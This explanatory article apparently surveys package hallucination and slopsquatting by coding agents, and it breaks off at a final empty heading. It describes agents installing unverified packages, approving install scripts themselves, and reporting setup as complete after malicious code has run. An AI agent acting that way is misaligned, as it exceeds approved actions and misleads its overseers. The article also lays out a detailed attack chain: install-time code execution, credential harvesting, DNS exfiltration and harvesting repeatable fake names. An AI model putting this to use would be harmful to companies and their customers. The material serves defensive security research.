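# Package hallucination by coding agents and the risk to internal databases

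## Packages, registries and coding agents

Package hallucination occurs when a large language model names a software package that does not exist in the registry it should come from. It is a security problem because almost anyone can register an unused package name. In an attack called slopsquatting, an attacker finds out which false names models tend to produce, publishes malicious code under one of them and waits for somebody to install it. In the first demonstrations, a person following a chatbot's advice installed the package. A coding agent is a language model that can read files, write code and run commands to finish a programming task. It can install the package itself, and the machine it uses may also hold the passwords to a company's customer database.

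### Packages and registries

A package is a bundle of reusable code that its author publishes under a name and a version number. Most programs rely on many packages, since installing one that reads spreadsheets or connects to a database is quicker than writing it. A package that a program needs in order to run is called a dependency. Packages have dependencies of their own, so one install command can install dozens of packages.

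Programmers get packages from a registry, a public service that stores them and supplies them by name. PyPI is the main one for Python and npm for JavaScript. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026), a study of five recent models, reports that in July 2026 PyPI had about 857,000 registered names and npm had about 4.2 million.

Anyone with an email address can claim a new name on PyPI or npm, as Churilov notes, and neither registry reviews first-time uploads. PyPI does keep a list of prohibited names, and it treats my-package, my_package and my.package as the same name (npm does not, as Nesbitt points out in *Typosquatting in package managers* (2025)). On npm, an organisation can own a scope, a prefix such as @ember/, and no outsider can publish under it. These rules stop some attacks. Churilov sent names that all five of his models had invented to PyPI's security team and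 to the security company Socket. Socket judged that 12 of the 18 npm names were open to an outsider, and PyPI's team judged that 41 of the more than one hundred PyPI names were.

Programmers install packages with a package manager, such as pip for Python, by typing a command like "pip install requests". The package manager looks up the name in the registry. If the name exists, the registry returns a list of versions and files. The package manager then picks a version, works out which other packages it needs, and downloads and installs them all, sometimes running code from the package in the process. If the name does not exist, the registry returns the web's standard "not found" code, 404, and the command fails harmlessly with an error message. But if someone later registers the name, the same command succeeds, and its output looks like that of any other successful install. SLSA (2024), a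 project that publishes security standards for the software supply chain, attributes this weakness to the fact that many package managers identify packages by name alone.

A project's manifest (package.json in JavaScript, often requirements.txt in Python) lists the packages its programmers chose, sometimes with a loose condition such as "version 2 or later". A lockfile records the exact version of every approved dependency, including the indirect ones, and usually a cryptographic hash of each file, so that a later install fails if the file has changed. Lockfiles protect a project against changes to packages it already uses, but they give much less protection when somebody adds a new one. The command "npm install" followed by a name ordinarily records whatever the registry returned in both files, so a malicious package added this way is locked in like any other.

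The name a Python program uses to import a package can differ from the name used to install it. For example, a program that processes images may contain the line "import cv2", but the package that provides cv2 is opencv-python. Researchers who count every unfamiliar import as a hallucination will therefore count too many. Churilov had to remove 26 PyPI names from an earlier version of his list because the models had written correct import statements. Installing a package by its import name is also dangerous, because a command to install cv2 fetches whatever is registered under that name, no matter who put it there.

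### How a coding agent works

A coding agent runs the code it writes and responds to the results, whereas a chat model only returns text. Suppose an employee asks for a script that exports a customer table to a spreadsheet. The agent reads the project's files, writes a script and runs it, but Python stops with an error because a module is missing. The agent adds the error to the model's input, the model writes an install command, and the agent runs the command and tries the script again. This repeats until the script works or the agent gives up. The error contains the module's import name, not the name of the package to install, so the agent has to get the package name elsewhere, and the most readily available source is the model's memory.

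The model only generates text, including commands. The program around it, called the harness, runs those commands. Depending on its settings, a harness may run an install command immediately, wait for a person to approve it, or refuse it. Whether an invented package name leads to an installation therefore depends partly on the harness, and the same model can be fairly safe in one product and vulnerable in another.

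The loop can help an agent recover from a false package name, but it can also increase the risk. If nobody has registered the name, the agent gets an error and can try something else. This wastes time, and *PackMonitor* (2026), a paper on preventing package hallucinations, mentions failed builds and disrupted deployments. Once an attacker has registered the name, the agent no longer gets that error, and the attacker's code may run in the agent's own environment. Each retry also gives the agent another chance to make up a package name.

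A harness can check package names before it acts on them. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) describes an experimental harness that collects the import statements from a model's answer and any pip commands in its code blocks, then runs each name through a two-step detector. If a name looks hallucinated, the harness has the model try again at a higher temperature (the setting that controls how random the output is), going from 0.7 to 1.0 to 1.2, and then passes the task to a different model. Two of these choices look questionable. Raising the temperature produces a different answer, but Gooding (2025) reports in *The Rise of Slopsquatting* that models hallucinate more packages at higher temperatures. The harness also ignores install commands in the prose of an answer. Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2025), in *Package Hallucinations*, a large study of 16 models, single this out as the most dangerous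 place for a false name, because there the model is telling the user directly what to install.

### Why models name packages that do not exist

A language model generates a package name as it generates any other text, by choosing likely continuations of what came before. It doesn't look the name up unless it has a tool for doing so. In *Slopsquatting meets dependency confusion*, Nesbitt (2025) gives the example of a request for code that parses YAML, a common format for configuration files. The model may write "import yaml_parser", a name that describes the task but, according to Nesbitt, belongs to no package on PyPI. Most Python programmers use PyYAML, which they import as "yaml". Real package names are often irregular for historical reasons like this, so a name that closely follows the general pattern can easily be false.

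Spracklen and colleagues think this results from how the models are built, and that better methods can reduce it but not remove it. Their explanation, that random sampling sometimes produces fabrications, is correct but incomplete, because it does not account for different models producing the same false name. Churilov suggests two reasons for that, though he tested neither. The first is that tutorials and forum posts often refer to a package by an informal name or by its module name, and all the AI companies train on much the same public text. The second is that models overextend naming conventions. For example, the JavaScript framework Ember has modules with names like @ember/service, which look like installable npm packages, but Ember ships them only inside its main package.

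Stale training data is another possible cause. Bar Lanyado, a security researcher then at Vulcan Cyber, suggested in *Can you trust ChatGPT’s package recommendations?* (2023) that a model might recommend a package that once existed but had since disappeared. This seems to be rare. Gooding reports that in the 16-model study, only 0.17% of the hallucinated names matched packages removed from PyPI between 2020 and 2022.

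Models may copy some false package names rather than invent them. Trend Micro's *The Mirage of AI Programming* examined ts-migrate-parser, a package that ChatGPT had recommended in September 2023 but that was on no public registry, and found the name in a file that someone had added to GitHub that June. This is at most weak evidence of copying. According to Lanyado, the GPT-3.5 model behind ChatGPT in mid-2023 had training data only up to September 2021, so if that model gave the answer, it cannot have learned the name from the file. It is just as possible that a model wrote the file.

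Two edge cases in the definition of package hallucination affect every count. First, a hallucinated name may exist in a different registry. Gooding reports that 8.7% of the hallucinated Python packages in the 16-model study were valid names on npm. They still count as hallucinations because a Python programmer's install command goes to PyPI, where the name may be free for an attacker to take. Second, someone may register a name after a model invents it. The name still counts as a hallucination, so Churilov compared the date each package first appeared with the time the model produced its name. A model or harness with live access to the registry can filter out names that do not exist, but the lookup shows only that a package exists now, so it does not catch packages that slopsquatters have already registered.

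### Three attacks on package names

Slopsquatting is one of several attacks in which the victim installs the wrong package because of its name. These attacks differ in where the wrong name comes from.

Typosquatting relies on human typing errors. If a programmer types "pip install reqeusts" instead of "pip install requests", and an attacker has registered the misspelled name, pip installs the attacker's code. Nesbitt dates the attack to at least 2016, when a student, Nikolai Tschacher, uploaded packages with slightly misspelled names for his bachelor's thesis. The packages ran on more than 17,000 machines and had administrator rights on half of them.

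Dependency confusion attacks don't require anyone to make a mistake. Companies often keep private packages on an internal registry, and a package manager may check both that registry and the public one. In Nesbitt's example, a company has a private package called acme-utils at version 1.2.0. An attacker publishes a package with the same name on public npm as version 99.0.0, and a package manager that prefers the higher version installs the attacker's package. Python's pip can do this too. Willison's *Dependency Confusion* points out that when pip's option for adding an extra registry is used, pip looks in both places and takes the highest version number. The security researcher Alex Birsan made the attack public in February 2021 after using it to run code inside more than 35 large companies, including Apple and Microsoft.

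In slopsquatting, an attacker registers a package name that a model invented, so the attack needs neither a user's typo nor a private package to imitate. Lanyado asked ChatGPT how to connect a Node.js program to the ArangoDB database, and it told him to install arangodb, which did not exist on npm (the real package is arangojs). He published a harmless package under that name, then posed as an unsuspecting user and asked a similar question. ChatGPT made the same recommendation, and he installed the package, which sent the machine's name and a directory path back to his server.

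Package hallucination overlaps with typosquatting more than these examples suggest. The security company Aikido argues that npm's protection against confusingly similar names does not help with invented ones, because they resemble nothing in particular. The npm data mostly support this. Of the 16 npm names that all five of Churilov's models invented, five were a single edit away from a registered package. On PyPI the figure was 49 of 88. Many invented names would pass for ordinary misspellings, and someone who finds a malicious package under such a name often cannot tell whether its author was counting on a person's typing error or a model's hallucination.

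Attackers could also combine slopsquatting with dependency confusion. If a model was trained on leaked company code, it may suggest the name of a private package, and an attacker who registers that name publicly might reach the company that uses it. Nesbitt, who proposed this combination in December 2025, called it speculative and knew of no cases.

### The first warnings and the name

Lanyado published his warning about the attack on 6 June 2023, about two years before it got its current name. He presented the technique as new and called it "AI package hallucination". He had asked ChatGPT popular programming questions from Stack Overflow and checked every package in the install commands it gave. The answers to more than 40 of 201 questions about Node.js, and more than 80 of 227 about Python, included at least one package that nobody had published. SiliconANGLE's *New report warns of cybersecurity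 risks in generative AI technology* (2023) covered the findings the same day.

Lanyado returned to the subject on 28 March 2024 in *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*, by which time he worked at Lasso Security. In the post, he says he did the earlier research at Vulcan Cyber. Later accounts sometimes confuse the two projects; Nesbitt, for example, credits the 2023 work to Lasso.

Seth Larson, security developer-in-residence at the Python Software Foundation, coined the word "slopsquatting" in April 2025. It combines "typosquatting" with "slop", a common term of abuse for AI output. According to Andrew Nesbitt, who created the package-data service Ecosyste.ms, he and Larson were discussing the logs that registries keep of failed requests. Every 404 in such a log is a name that someone tried to install, so the log is useful to defenders but also gives attackers a list of names to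 register. Nesbitt remarked that the practice needed a good name, Larson suggested one, and Nesbitt posted it on the social network Mastodon. The post called slopsquatting "the AI brother of typosquatting" and named Larson as the source of the term. Gooding referred to the post on 8 April and credited both men, and Willison (2025) reproduced its text on 12 April.

Larson said in The Register's *LLMs can’t stop making up software dependencies and sabotaging everything* (2025) that, without more transparency, it was difficult, and probably impossible, to work out how many attempted installs came from hallucinated names.

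## How an invented package name can lead to a customer database

Suppose a company asks a coding agent to write a Python script that exports new customer records to a spreadsheet every night. The agent works on a developer's laptop, and the finished script will run on the company's servers. If the model makes up a package name, an attacker could end up with the customer records. This hypothetical example shows that each step is possible, but not how often any of them happens.

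Churilov divides a slopsquatting attack into six stages, from collecting invented names to running malicious code on the victim's machine. Uploading packages is free, so the attacker's only cost is querying the model, which Churilov puts at about $1,160 for a survey the size of his own.

Churilov's chain stops once the code is running. To steal customer records, the code must then find a database password or the records themselves, and send the password or records out of the company's network.

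### From the request to an installed package

The company wants all the phone numbers in the export to follow one format, so the model writes a script that imports a small utility package, here called `<invented-name>`. (Neither PyPI nor npm accepts angle brackets in a name, so nobody can register this placeholder.) The attack works only if the invented name exactly matches one that an attacker has registered. It fails at this step if the model writes the formatting code itself or picks a package the project already uses. The script may not need an outside package, since Python's standard library can write a file that any spreadsheet program opens.

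Next, the agent runs "pip install" followed by the invented name, if the harness allows the command or a person approves it. A developer who installs a package by hand usually glances at the command before pressing enter. In *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised*, a study of agents that follow tampered setup instructions, Bagmar and Saraf (2026) argue that this brief, incidental check has kept unverified installs survivable, and that agents remove it. A person who has to approve the command can still stop the install by asking why the project needs a package that nobody on the team has heard of, but is less likely to ask after handling many approval requests that day.

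The result depends on whether anyone has registered the name. If nobody has, the install fails harmlessly, and the agent may then write the formatting function itself. If an attacker has, the install succeeds. This is the dangerous outcome, but it looks like progress in the agent's log because the missing-module error disappears and the agent moves on to the next task.

A failed install is harmless only if it failed because the package name does not exist. An install that finds the package and then fails partway through may already have run some of the attacker's code. If the agent has added the invented name to requirements.txt and nobody removes it, every later build will look for it on PyPI, and the first build after an attacker registers the name will find the attacker's package.

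The attacker's package also has to be available when the agent tries to install it. PyPI may have removed it by then, or the company may restrict its machines to an internal registry that holds only approved packages. In either case, pip returns an error and the attack stops.

### When the package's code runs

Downloading a package does not by itself run its code. When the code first runs depends on the programming language and the format in which the attacker published the package.

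A Python package can come as a source distribution, which contains the author's files and instructions for building them, or as a wheel, which the author has already built. According to pip's documentation, pip runs a source distribution's setup.py once to find out what the package needs, and again to build a wheel. The package's author writes setup.py, an ordinary program that can do anything the user running pip can do. It first runs while pip is still working out which packages to install, so even a build that fails can be dangerous. As zahlman points out in *Python packaging*, pip does not give up administrator rights before it builds a package. If the agent runs as the administrator, as it may well do inside a container, the attacker's setup.py will have administrator rights too.

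Wheels are safer than source distributions at this stage. Veracode's *Python Package Installation Attacks* explains that a wheel is a renamed zip file, which pip unpacks without running any of its code. But if any of the wheel's dependencies is available only as a source distribution, pip has to build it, which runs code. The attacker can also choose not to publish a wheel. The option `--only-binary=:all:` makes pip reject source distributions, and zahlman recommends it to anyone who expects wheels to be available.

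For a coding agent, a wheel usually only delays the attack. The agent installed the package because its script imports it, so it will probably run the script next, and importing a Python package runs the package's code. Bagmar and Saraf demonstrated this with a harmless test package on their own registry. The package name was not invented; the agent got the package's location from the project's README file. In the runs where the attack worked, the agent installed the package and then imported it to check the setup. On import, the package sent the names of the machine's environment variables to the researchers' server, and the agent reported that setup was complete, with no warning. In other runs, an agent downloaded the wheel, unpacked it without installing it, found the suspicious code and refused to continue. An agent can safely read a wheel's files before installing it, and doing so prevents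 the attack if the agent recognises the malicious code.

Some wheels can run code without being imported. Each time Python starts, it checks certain folders for files ending in .pth. According to the *site* documentation, Python runs any executable lines in them, whether or not a program uses the package they came with. Schneier (2026), in *Python Supply-Chain Compromise*, reproduces a report that a malicious release of litellm, a genuine and popular package, worked this way. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes the malware as running on install, but code in a .pth file doesn't run until Python next starts. If an agent is testing a Python script on the machine, that may be seconds later.

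An npm package can include lifecycle scripts, which are commands that the package manager runs at set points. Until July 2026, npm automatically ran the preinstall, install and postinstall scripts of every dependency. According to GitHub, which owns npm, attackers used these scripts to steal credentials during installation instead of waiting for somebody to run the program. GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026) announced that npm version 12 would no longer run them unless the project explicitly allows them. GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) explains that the block also covers packages that have no install script but contain a file called binding.gyp, which used to make npm start a build automatically. The project's list of approved packages is stored in package.json, so everyone working on the project shares it.

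This change closes the quickest route on npm, but only for people who have npm 12. A release of Node.js 26, the program that runs JavaScript outside a browser, still came with npm 11.19.0 after version 12 was out. An agent could also approve the scripts itself if its harness lets it run npm's approval command. According to heise online's *npm tackles its riskiest security issues*, version 12 does nothing about malicious code in the main body of a package. A JavaScript version of the export script would run that code as soon as it loaded the package, much as a Python script does with a wheel.

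A warning after installation is of limited use because the package's code may already have run. Bagmar and Saraf count an attack as successful whenever the agent runs the install command for the attacker's package, even if the agent then corrects the name or alerts the user. If the package is a wheel, there may still be time to delete it before anything imports it, but a source distribution runs setup.py during installation.

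### What the code can read

The attacker's code runs as the user who started the install, so it can read whatever that user can read without exploiting a software flaw. On a laptop, that may include saved logins, keys for other machines and the settings files of every project the developer works on.

Environment variables are a particular risk. These are named values, such as DATABASE_URL, that one program normally passes on to any program it starts. Companies often store database passwords in them to keep them out of the source code. If a developer starts the agent from a terminal that holds such a password, the agent's commands inherit it, and so do pip and the setup.py that pip runs. Telling the model to keep secrets would make no difference, because setup.py can read the password directly and the model may never have seen it. Bagmar and Saraf found that the agent's process inherited the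 developer's full environment, including API keys (passwords for online services) and cloud credentials.

The attack can continue only if the attacker's code can reach something worth stealing. If the agent works in a container with none of the developer's files or passwords, and tests the script on made-up customer data, the code can run without giving the attacker anything of value.

### The torchtriton compromise

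In December 2022, an attacker stole data from the machines of developers who had used an ordinary pip install to get a nightly build of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. The nightly builds, which contain PyTorch's latest unfinished work, needed a package called torchtriton that PyTorch kept on its own package index. The attacker uploaded a malicious package with the same name to PyPI, and pip installed that one instead. PyTorch told everyone who had installed a nightly build on Linux with pip between 25 and 30 December to uninstall it immediately.

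This was dependency confusion. The users typed the right command, and no model had invented a package name, so the case is a precedent only for the later steps, from the installed package to the stolen credentials.

The malicious program collected the machine's name, the user's name and all the environment variables. It also read the user's Git settings, the folder that holds SSH keys (which developers use to log in to other machines) and the first 1,000 files in the home directory, and uploaded any file smaller than 99,999 bytes. A database password in an environment variable would have been stolen too, although PyTorch did not report that anyone used the data to get into a database. The program sent everything out as encrypted DNS queries. Computers use DNS to look up internet addresses, and a firewall that only watches web traffic could miss data leaving this way.

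Bagmar and Saraf write that the attack took keys and environment variables from anyone who ran the standard install. According to PyTorch, however, the stable releases were not affected, and the malicious program ran only when code imported the triton package, which PyTorch did not do by default. A user could therefore have installed the package and lost nothing, as with any wheel that is never imported. The export script is more exposed because it imports its utility package every time it runs.

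PyTorch renamed its dependency and registered a harmless placeholder on PyPI so that nobody could repeat the attack. It could do this because it knew which name to protect. No project owns an invented name, so usually no maintainer has a reason to register it first.

### From a password to customer records

Once the attacker's code has found a database password, it can connect to the database from the machine it is already on, provided that machine can reach the database over the network. To steal customer records, the code also needs an account with permission to read the customer table and a way to send the records out. The theft would fail if the account could read only test data or if the network blocked connections to unfamiliar addresses.

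The malicious code can also send out just the password, which is a much smaller piece of data, and the attacker can log in later. This works only if the database accepts connections from outside the company, which many don't, and the password is still valid. Stolen cloud credentials might get the attacker around the restriction on outside connections. If they give access to the company's backups, for instance, the attacker can copy the customer table without connecting to the live database.

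In this example, the attacker may not need a password, because the script reads each customer record and passes the phone number to the utility package for formatting. Python runs an imported package in the same process as the script, so the malicious code can also search memory for the rest of the record or use the database connection that the script has already opened. Read-only access, a common safeguard, would prevent the code from changing or deleting records but not from copying them, since the export has to read them.

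### Laptop, build server and production

How much the attacker can get depends on where the code runs. A build server is a machine that automatically installs a project's dependencies, tests the program and prepares it for release. Production is the set of machines that run the finished program with real data. The table shows common arrangements, not measurements, and companies differ.

| | Developer's laptop | Build server | Production |
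|---|---|---|---|
| Secrets | Personal logins, SSH keys, cloud credentials, project settings | Credentials for publishing and deploying software | The program's own database password and service keys |
| Network access | The open internet, and often internal systems | The internet, for downloading packages; sometimes internal systems | The live database; internet access varies |
| Database rights | Usually a test database; sometimes the live one, for fixing faults | Usually a temporary test database; sometimes rights to update the live one | Whatever the program needs, which here includes reading customer records |
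| When the package's code can run | At installation and when the agent tests the script | At installation and during automated tests | Every night, when the export runs |

The attacker's code can start most easily on the developer's laptop, but the laptop may hold no customer data. If the developer works with a test database, the code might find only made-up customers there. The attack can still reach real customer data if the agent saves the invented name in requirements.txt and commits that file with the script, adding both to the project's shared history. The company's own systems then spread the package without further action by the attacker. *PackMonitor* lists the compromise of downstream systems among the consequences of installing such a package, and a committed dependency is a simple way for that to happen.

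Next, the build server reads requirements.txt and installs everything in it, often as soon as someone proposes a change. Bagmar and Saraf point out that a build server may run new dependencies before any human has looked at them, though they did not test this. JavaScript projects face the same problem. Build servers usually install their packages with "npm ci", and npm's documentation lists preinstall, install and postinstall stages for that command too. A lockfile would not help, because the agent's install would already have recorded the attacker's file in it.

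A build server's credentials can be more valuable to an attacker than a developer's. If they allow software releases, the attacker could use them to change other programs that connect to the customer database. GitHub says removing long-lived credentials from build systems is the most effective way to disrupt these attacks. It is also testing a feature that logs every outgoing connection from its own build service but does not yet block them.

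If the tests pass, the company bundles the script with its dependencies and copies them to production. To reach production, the malicious package has to do its advertised job reasonably well. Otherwise the agent will probably replace it when the script fails, or the automated tests will catch the error. A human reviewer also has to accept the new dependency, and can still stop the attack by checking the package's history first.

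That night, the export runs with the live database password and permission to read every customer record. Nobody is watching an agent's log any more, and to the company the scheduled job looks normal. If the production servers can connect only to the database and the spreadsheet's destination, the malicious code may have no way to send the records out. Removing the package from PyPI will no longer stop the malicious code, because the servers already have their own copy.

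## How often models invent package names, and which names recur

In the export script example, one invented name leads to everything else. How often models invent names depends on the model and the user's request, and published figures also depend heavily on how researchers count. For an attacker, a name is only worth registering if models will produce it again.

### Counting invented names

In most studies, researchers send a model thousands of programming questions, extract the package names from its responses, and look up each name in the registry. They count any name missing from the registry as invented.

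Researchers report the result as one of two rates:

- mention rate = invented names ÷ all package names in the responses
- response rate = responses with at least one invented name ÷ all responses

The mention rate counts a name every time it appears, while the response rate is the share of responses with at least one invented name. Suppose a model answers ten questions and names 20 packages, four of them invented. The mention rate is 4 ÷ 20, or 20%, however the invented names are spread across the responses. The response rate is 1 ÷ 10, or 10%, if all four are in one response, and 40% if they are in four different responses.

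Writers often confuse the mention rate, which is the share of package references that are invented, with the share of samples that contain an invented name. The best-known figure in the field, 19.7%, is a mention rate. Endor Labs, a security company, cites the Cloud Security Alliance for the claim that 19.7% of samples contained an invented name, but in a table on the same page it correctly describes the figure as a share of package references. Gooding writes that the two worst models hallucinated in over a third of their outputs, but that figure is also a mention rate and applies only to JavaScript.

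Extracting the names is the hardest step, because you can't tell from an import statement which package to install. Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) used three methods in *We Have a Package for You!*, the full paper on the 16-model study. They collected every "pip install" and "npm install" command in the responses. They also gave each piece of code back to the model that wrote it and asked which packages it needed, and they asked the model which packages would help with the original question. Nearly all the names came from asking the models. For GPT-4 Turbo, install commands supplied only 1,381 of the 76,313 Python package names.

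When the researchers asked which packages would help with a question, they told the model to begin its response with a package name. The model had to name one even if plain Python was enough, so the prompt itself can lead to invented names.

Churilov took names only from install commands and import statements that the models wrote unprompted. Djire, Barr and colleagues (2026) asked for a list of packages, with no code, in the main test of *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*. All three studies report mention rates, but they measure somewhat different behaviour.

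### The models of 2023 and 2024

Spracklen and colleagues took half their questions from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, choosing the most popular ones under each of 240 topics. For the other half, they had Llama 2 write a programming task from the description of each of the most downloaded packages on PyPI and npm. They tested 16 models in Python and 14 of those in JavaScript. Each model generated 19,200 code samples per language, for a total of 576,000.

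The models produced 2.23 million package names, of which 440,445 (19.7%) did not exist. These included 205,474 distinct names. The three commercial models, all from OpenAI, invented an average of 5.2% of the names they produced, compared with 21.7% for the 13 open models, which anyone can download. The rate was 21.3% for JavaScript and 15.8% for Python. Rates in individual tests ranged from 3.59% for GPT-4 Turbo in Python to 35.71% for CodeLlama 7B in JavaScript.

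The open models' worse results may be due more to their size than to their openness. Most of them were small, with 1 to 34 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The researchers also ran compressed versions of them, but say the compression makes little difference.

The OpenAI models also invented packages much less often than in Lanyado's earlier tests. Spracklen and colleagues cite his rates as 24.2% for GPT-3.5 and 22.2% for GPT-4, four to six times their own. Part of the gap may come from a difference in what was counted. In his 2023 post, Lanyado counted answers that contained at least one unpublished package. If he did so again for these figures, they are not comparable with Spracklen and colleagues' rates, which are shares of all package mentions.

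Other researchers found the same problem with other methods. According to Djire and colleagues, *Importing Phantoms* (Krishna and colleagues, 2025) showed that the hallucination rate varies with the programming language, model size and how specific the prompt is. *PackMonitor* describes HFuzzer, a tool that tests models with automatically varied prompts. Its makers found that most models, including commercial ones, invented a substantial number of package names.

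### Five models of 2026

Churilov put the same questions to five newer models in April 2026 and collected 199,840 responses. He rechecked the names in November and replaced all his earlier figures, which were about a quarter higher. The table gives the corrected rates. A refusal here is any response without usable code, including an empty one.

| Model | Mention rate, Python | Mention rate, JavaScript | Mention rate, both | Response rate, both | Refusals |
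|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.38% | 2.04% | 3.63% | 2.34% | 1.27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.13% | 1.67% | 4.09% | 2.75% | 18.77% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.64% | 2.74% | 4.77% | 3.39% | 8.11% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 5.51% | 2.93% | 4.80% | 2.66% | 1.97% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.95% | 2.67% | 5.02% | 2.15% | 31.51% |

GPT-5.4-mini has the highest mention rate but the lowest response rate, mainly because it refused almost a third of the questions. A refusal contains no package names, so it lowers the response rate without affecting the mention rate. When GPT-5.4-mini did answer, about 3.1% of its responses contained an invented name, which puts it in the middle of the five models. The mention rates of Gemini, DeepSeek and GPT-5.4-mini are too close to rank reliably.

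Churilov concludes that the new models are level with the best commercial models of 2024, since Claude Haiku 4.5 invents package names at almost the same rate (3.63%) as GPT-4 Turbo (3.59%). However, GPT-4 Turbo's figure is for Python alone, so the fairer comparison is with Haiku's Python rate of 4.38%.

On these figures, commercial models have improved only in JavaScript. Python mention rates were between 3.6% and 5.8% for the three OpenAI models of 2024, and are between 4.4% and 6.0% for the five models of 2026. In JavaScript, the range fell from between 4.0% and 8.7% to between 1.7% and 2.9%. Even the JavaScript improvement is uncertain, because one study asked the models for packages and the other extracted the names from code the models wrote.

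Churilov's models invented more names on the tasks that Llama 2 had written (4.8% and 5.4% in its two subsets) than on the Stack Overflow questions (2.3% and 3.1%). He suggests this is because machine-written tasks are less like the models' training data. But in the 2024 study, the Stack Overflow questions gave the higher rate in 29 of the 30 tests. Many of those questions need no package, and that study made the models name one anyway, so the reversal may come from the method rather than the models.

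Small open models still invent package names much more often. Churilov's only open model, DeepSeek V3.2, performs like the commercial ones, so he considers open models level with closed ones at the frontier, but he does not claim this for smaller models. Djire and colleagues tested eight open models with between 1 and 8 billion parameters in Python, JavaScript, Ruby and Rust. With ordinary settings, the overall mention rates ranged from 16.1% for Mistral 7B to 47.9% for Qwen 1.5B. A company that runs a small model on its own machines to keep its code private may therefore get many more invented names than one that uses a large model.

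They also calculated the rate for each prompt and averaged the results, so that prompts with long and short lists of packages counted equally. This lowered the figure for Qwen 1.5B in Rust from 63.1% to 39.8%. Most of the invented names were in long lists, which suggests that a model asked for many packages runs out of real ones and invents the rest. Similarly, the 2024 study found that models that named more distinct packages had higher mention rates.

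The wording of a prompt can matter more than the choice of model. In *Names Can Hurt*, Akash Raj and Sargam Sahu gave local coding models 300 prompts. The hallucination rate was 0–10% on routine programming tasks but 40–73% on prompts designed to make a model invent a package. When Djire and colleagues told models to install and use packages that did not exist, Mistral 7B's mention rate rose from 7.6–24.9%, depending on the language, to 46.6–76.6%. A user who misremembers a package name and asks the model to use it accidentally writes the same kind of prompt.

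### Errors in the count

A package name can be missing from a researcher's list without being invented. In earlier versions of his paper, Churilov compared names with lists of registered packages from 2025. Some packages had appeared after the lists were made but before the models named them, so he wrongly counted them as invented. Because he later corrected the counts for the same responses, the change shows how much this error affected them.

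He now checks each name against the live registry by two methods, and repeats both at least 12 hours later. He counts a name as missing only if all four checks agree that it is.

A larger error came from counting correct import names as invented packages. These made up 189 of the 1,394 names he had first counted for Claude Haiku 4.5, repeats included. Another 51 were names of packages that already existed, and 44 were names no registry would accept. After these and a few smaller corrections, 1,098 remained. On npm, fewer than half of the distinct names remained (536 of 1,146), and the largest group he removed was file paths, template placeholders and other text that was never a package name.

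His count probably includes some real packages and misses some invented ones. The list he used to match imports with packages covers only about 1,157 common import names, so he still counts some rarer ones as invented. He also did not check packages after the first in each "pip install" command, requirements files, or the commands of other package managers. A coding agent may well put an invented name in those places.

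The standard library causes a different error. Modules such as os and json come with Python and are not on PyPI, so a researcher who checks only PyPI will count them as invented if a model lists them as packages. In Djire and colleagues' Python results with ordinary settings, the average mention rate was 32.3% when they checked names against PyPI alone and 24.7% when they also checked the standard library, an overestimate of 7.6 points. The largest overestimate, 9.4 points, occurred when the models reviewed and revised their own lists.

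Churilov checked for the same error and found no standard-library names among his candidates. He does not explain why, but the most likely reason is that the two studies obtained names differently. A model asked to list useful packages can easily include json, but nobody writes an install command for it. Python code does import json, so his software must have either dropped such imports before the check or recognised them as valid. His totals suggest that it dropped them, since Claude Haiku 4.5's figures imply about 30,000 package names in almost 40,000 responses, which seems too few if they included every import of os or json.

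Djire and colleagues conclude that earlier work overstated Python hallucination rates by up to 9.4 points. Their experiment does not support such a general claim, because they measured the error only on their own small models. GPT-4 Turbo's Python rate in 2024 was 3.59%, so it cannot have been overstated by more than 3.59 points. The older figures for weaker models may be too high, but subtracting a fixed amount would not correct them.

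*Names Can Hurt* counts some packages already registered on PyPI as hallucinations, which other studies leave out. They make up half of the names it flags and include pil and faiss. A classifier identified them as low-quality lookalikes of well-known projects. These packages may be risky to install, but models did not necessarily invent their names. Programmers install Pillow and faiss-cpu but import them as PIL and faiss, so a model that writes "pip install faiss" may be using the import name.

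### Whether the same name comes back

Slopsquatting would be of little use to attackers if models invented a different name every time. Spracklen and colleagues tested this by taking 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and running each one ten more times. The same name came back more than once for 58% of the prompts, including 43% where it came back every time, and never came back for 39%. In their later article for the magazine *;login:*, they round the 43% to 45% and report that about 60% of the names reappeared at least once.

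These figures cover only Python prompts that had already produced an invented name, so they do not mean that 43% of all prompts reliably produce one. The settings may also have made the names look more stable than they are in normal use. In the main experiment, the models wrote code at a temperature of 0.7 but answered the questions about packages at 0.01, which removes almost all randomness. If the repeats used the same settings, a model asked the same question would give nearly the same list each time, whether the names were real or invented.

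Even so, the result is useful to an attacker, who can find the stable names by repeating a few hundred questions and discarding any name that appears only once. The test does not show whether a name also comes back when the question changes, and real users rarely word a request in exactly the same way.

The most common invented names probably recur across different prompts. Churilov ran each prompt only once per model, and the 104 names that all five models invented appeared 2,699 times in total, an average of 26 times each, or about five per model. Some of these may be repeats within a single response, for instance in an install command and again in an import, but such repeats are unlikely to explain most of them.

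### How invented names resemble real ones

Spracklen and colleagues measured how far each invented Python name was from the nearest real one. They used Levenshtein distance, the number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one name into the other. The misspelling "reqeusts", for example, is at distance 2 from "requests". Articles about slopsquatting often divide invented names into typing errors, mixtures of real names and pure inventions, usually with figures from this study, but the study did not classify names in this way.

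Of 76,489 distinct invented names, 13.4% were at a distance of 1 or 2, 37.9% at 3 to 5, and 48.6% at 6 or more. The last group includes the 20.2% of all names at a distance of 10 or more.

The edit distances cannot show that the closest group are simple typos or that the most distant are fully fabricated, which is how Gooding describes them. A model that adds "-client" to a real package name has made seven edits but has not made up the whole name. A name one letter away from a real package could come from a spelling error, or from a plausible guess that happens to resemble one of the hundreds of thousands of names on PyPI. The measurement does show that an attacker who looks only for misspellings of popular packages will miss most invented names.

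The names that all five of the 2026 models share are much closer to real ones. More than half are one edit away from a real name, and these account for 1,571 of the 2,699 mentions. Part of the difference may be because PyPI has grown by about half since the older study, when it had about 573,000 packages. The more names PyPI has, the closer the nearest one is likely to be. For this reason, Churilov stopped using an edit distance of 2, which matched 81 of the 104 names and so revealed little.

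### Names that different models share

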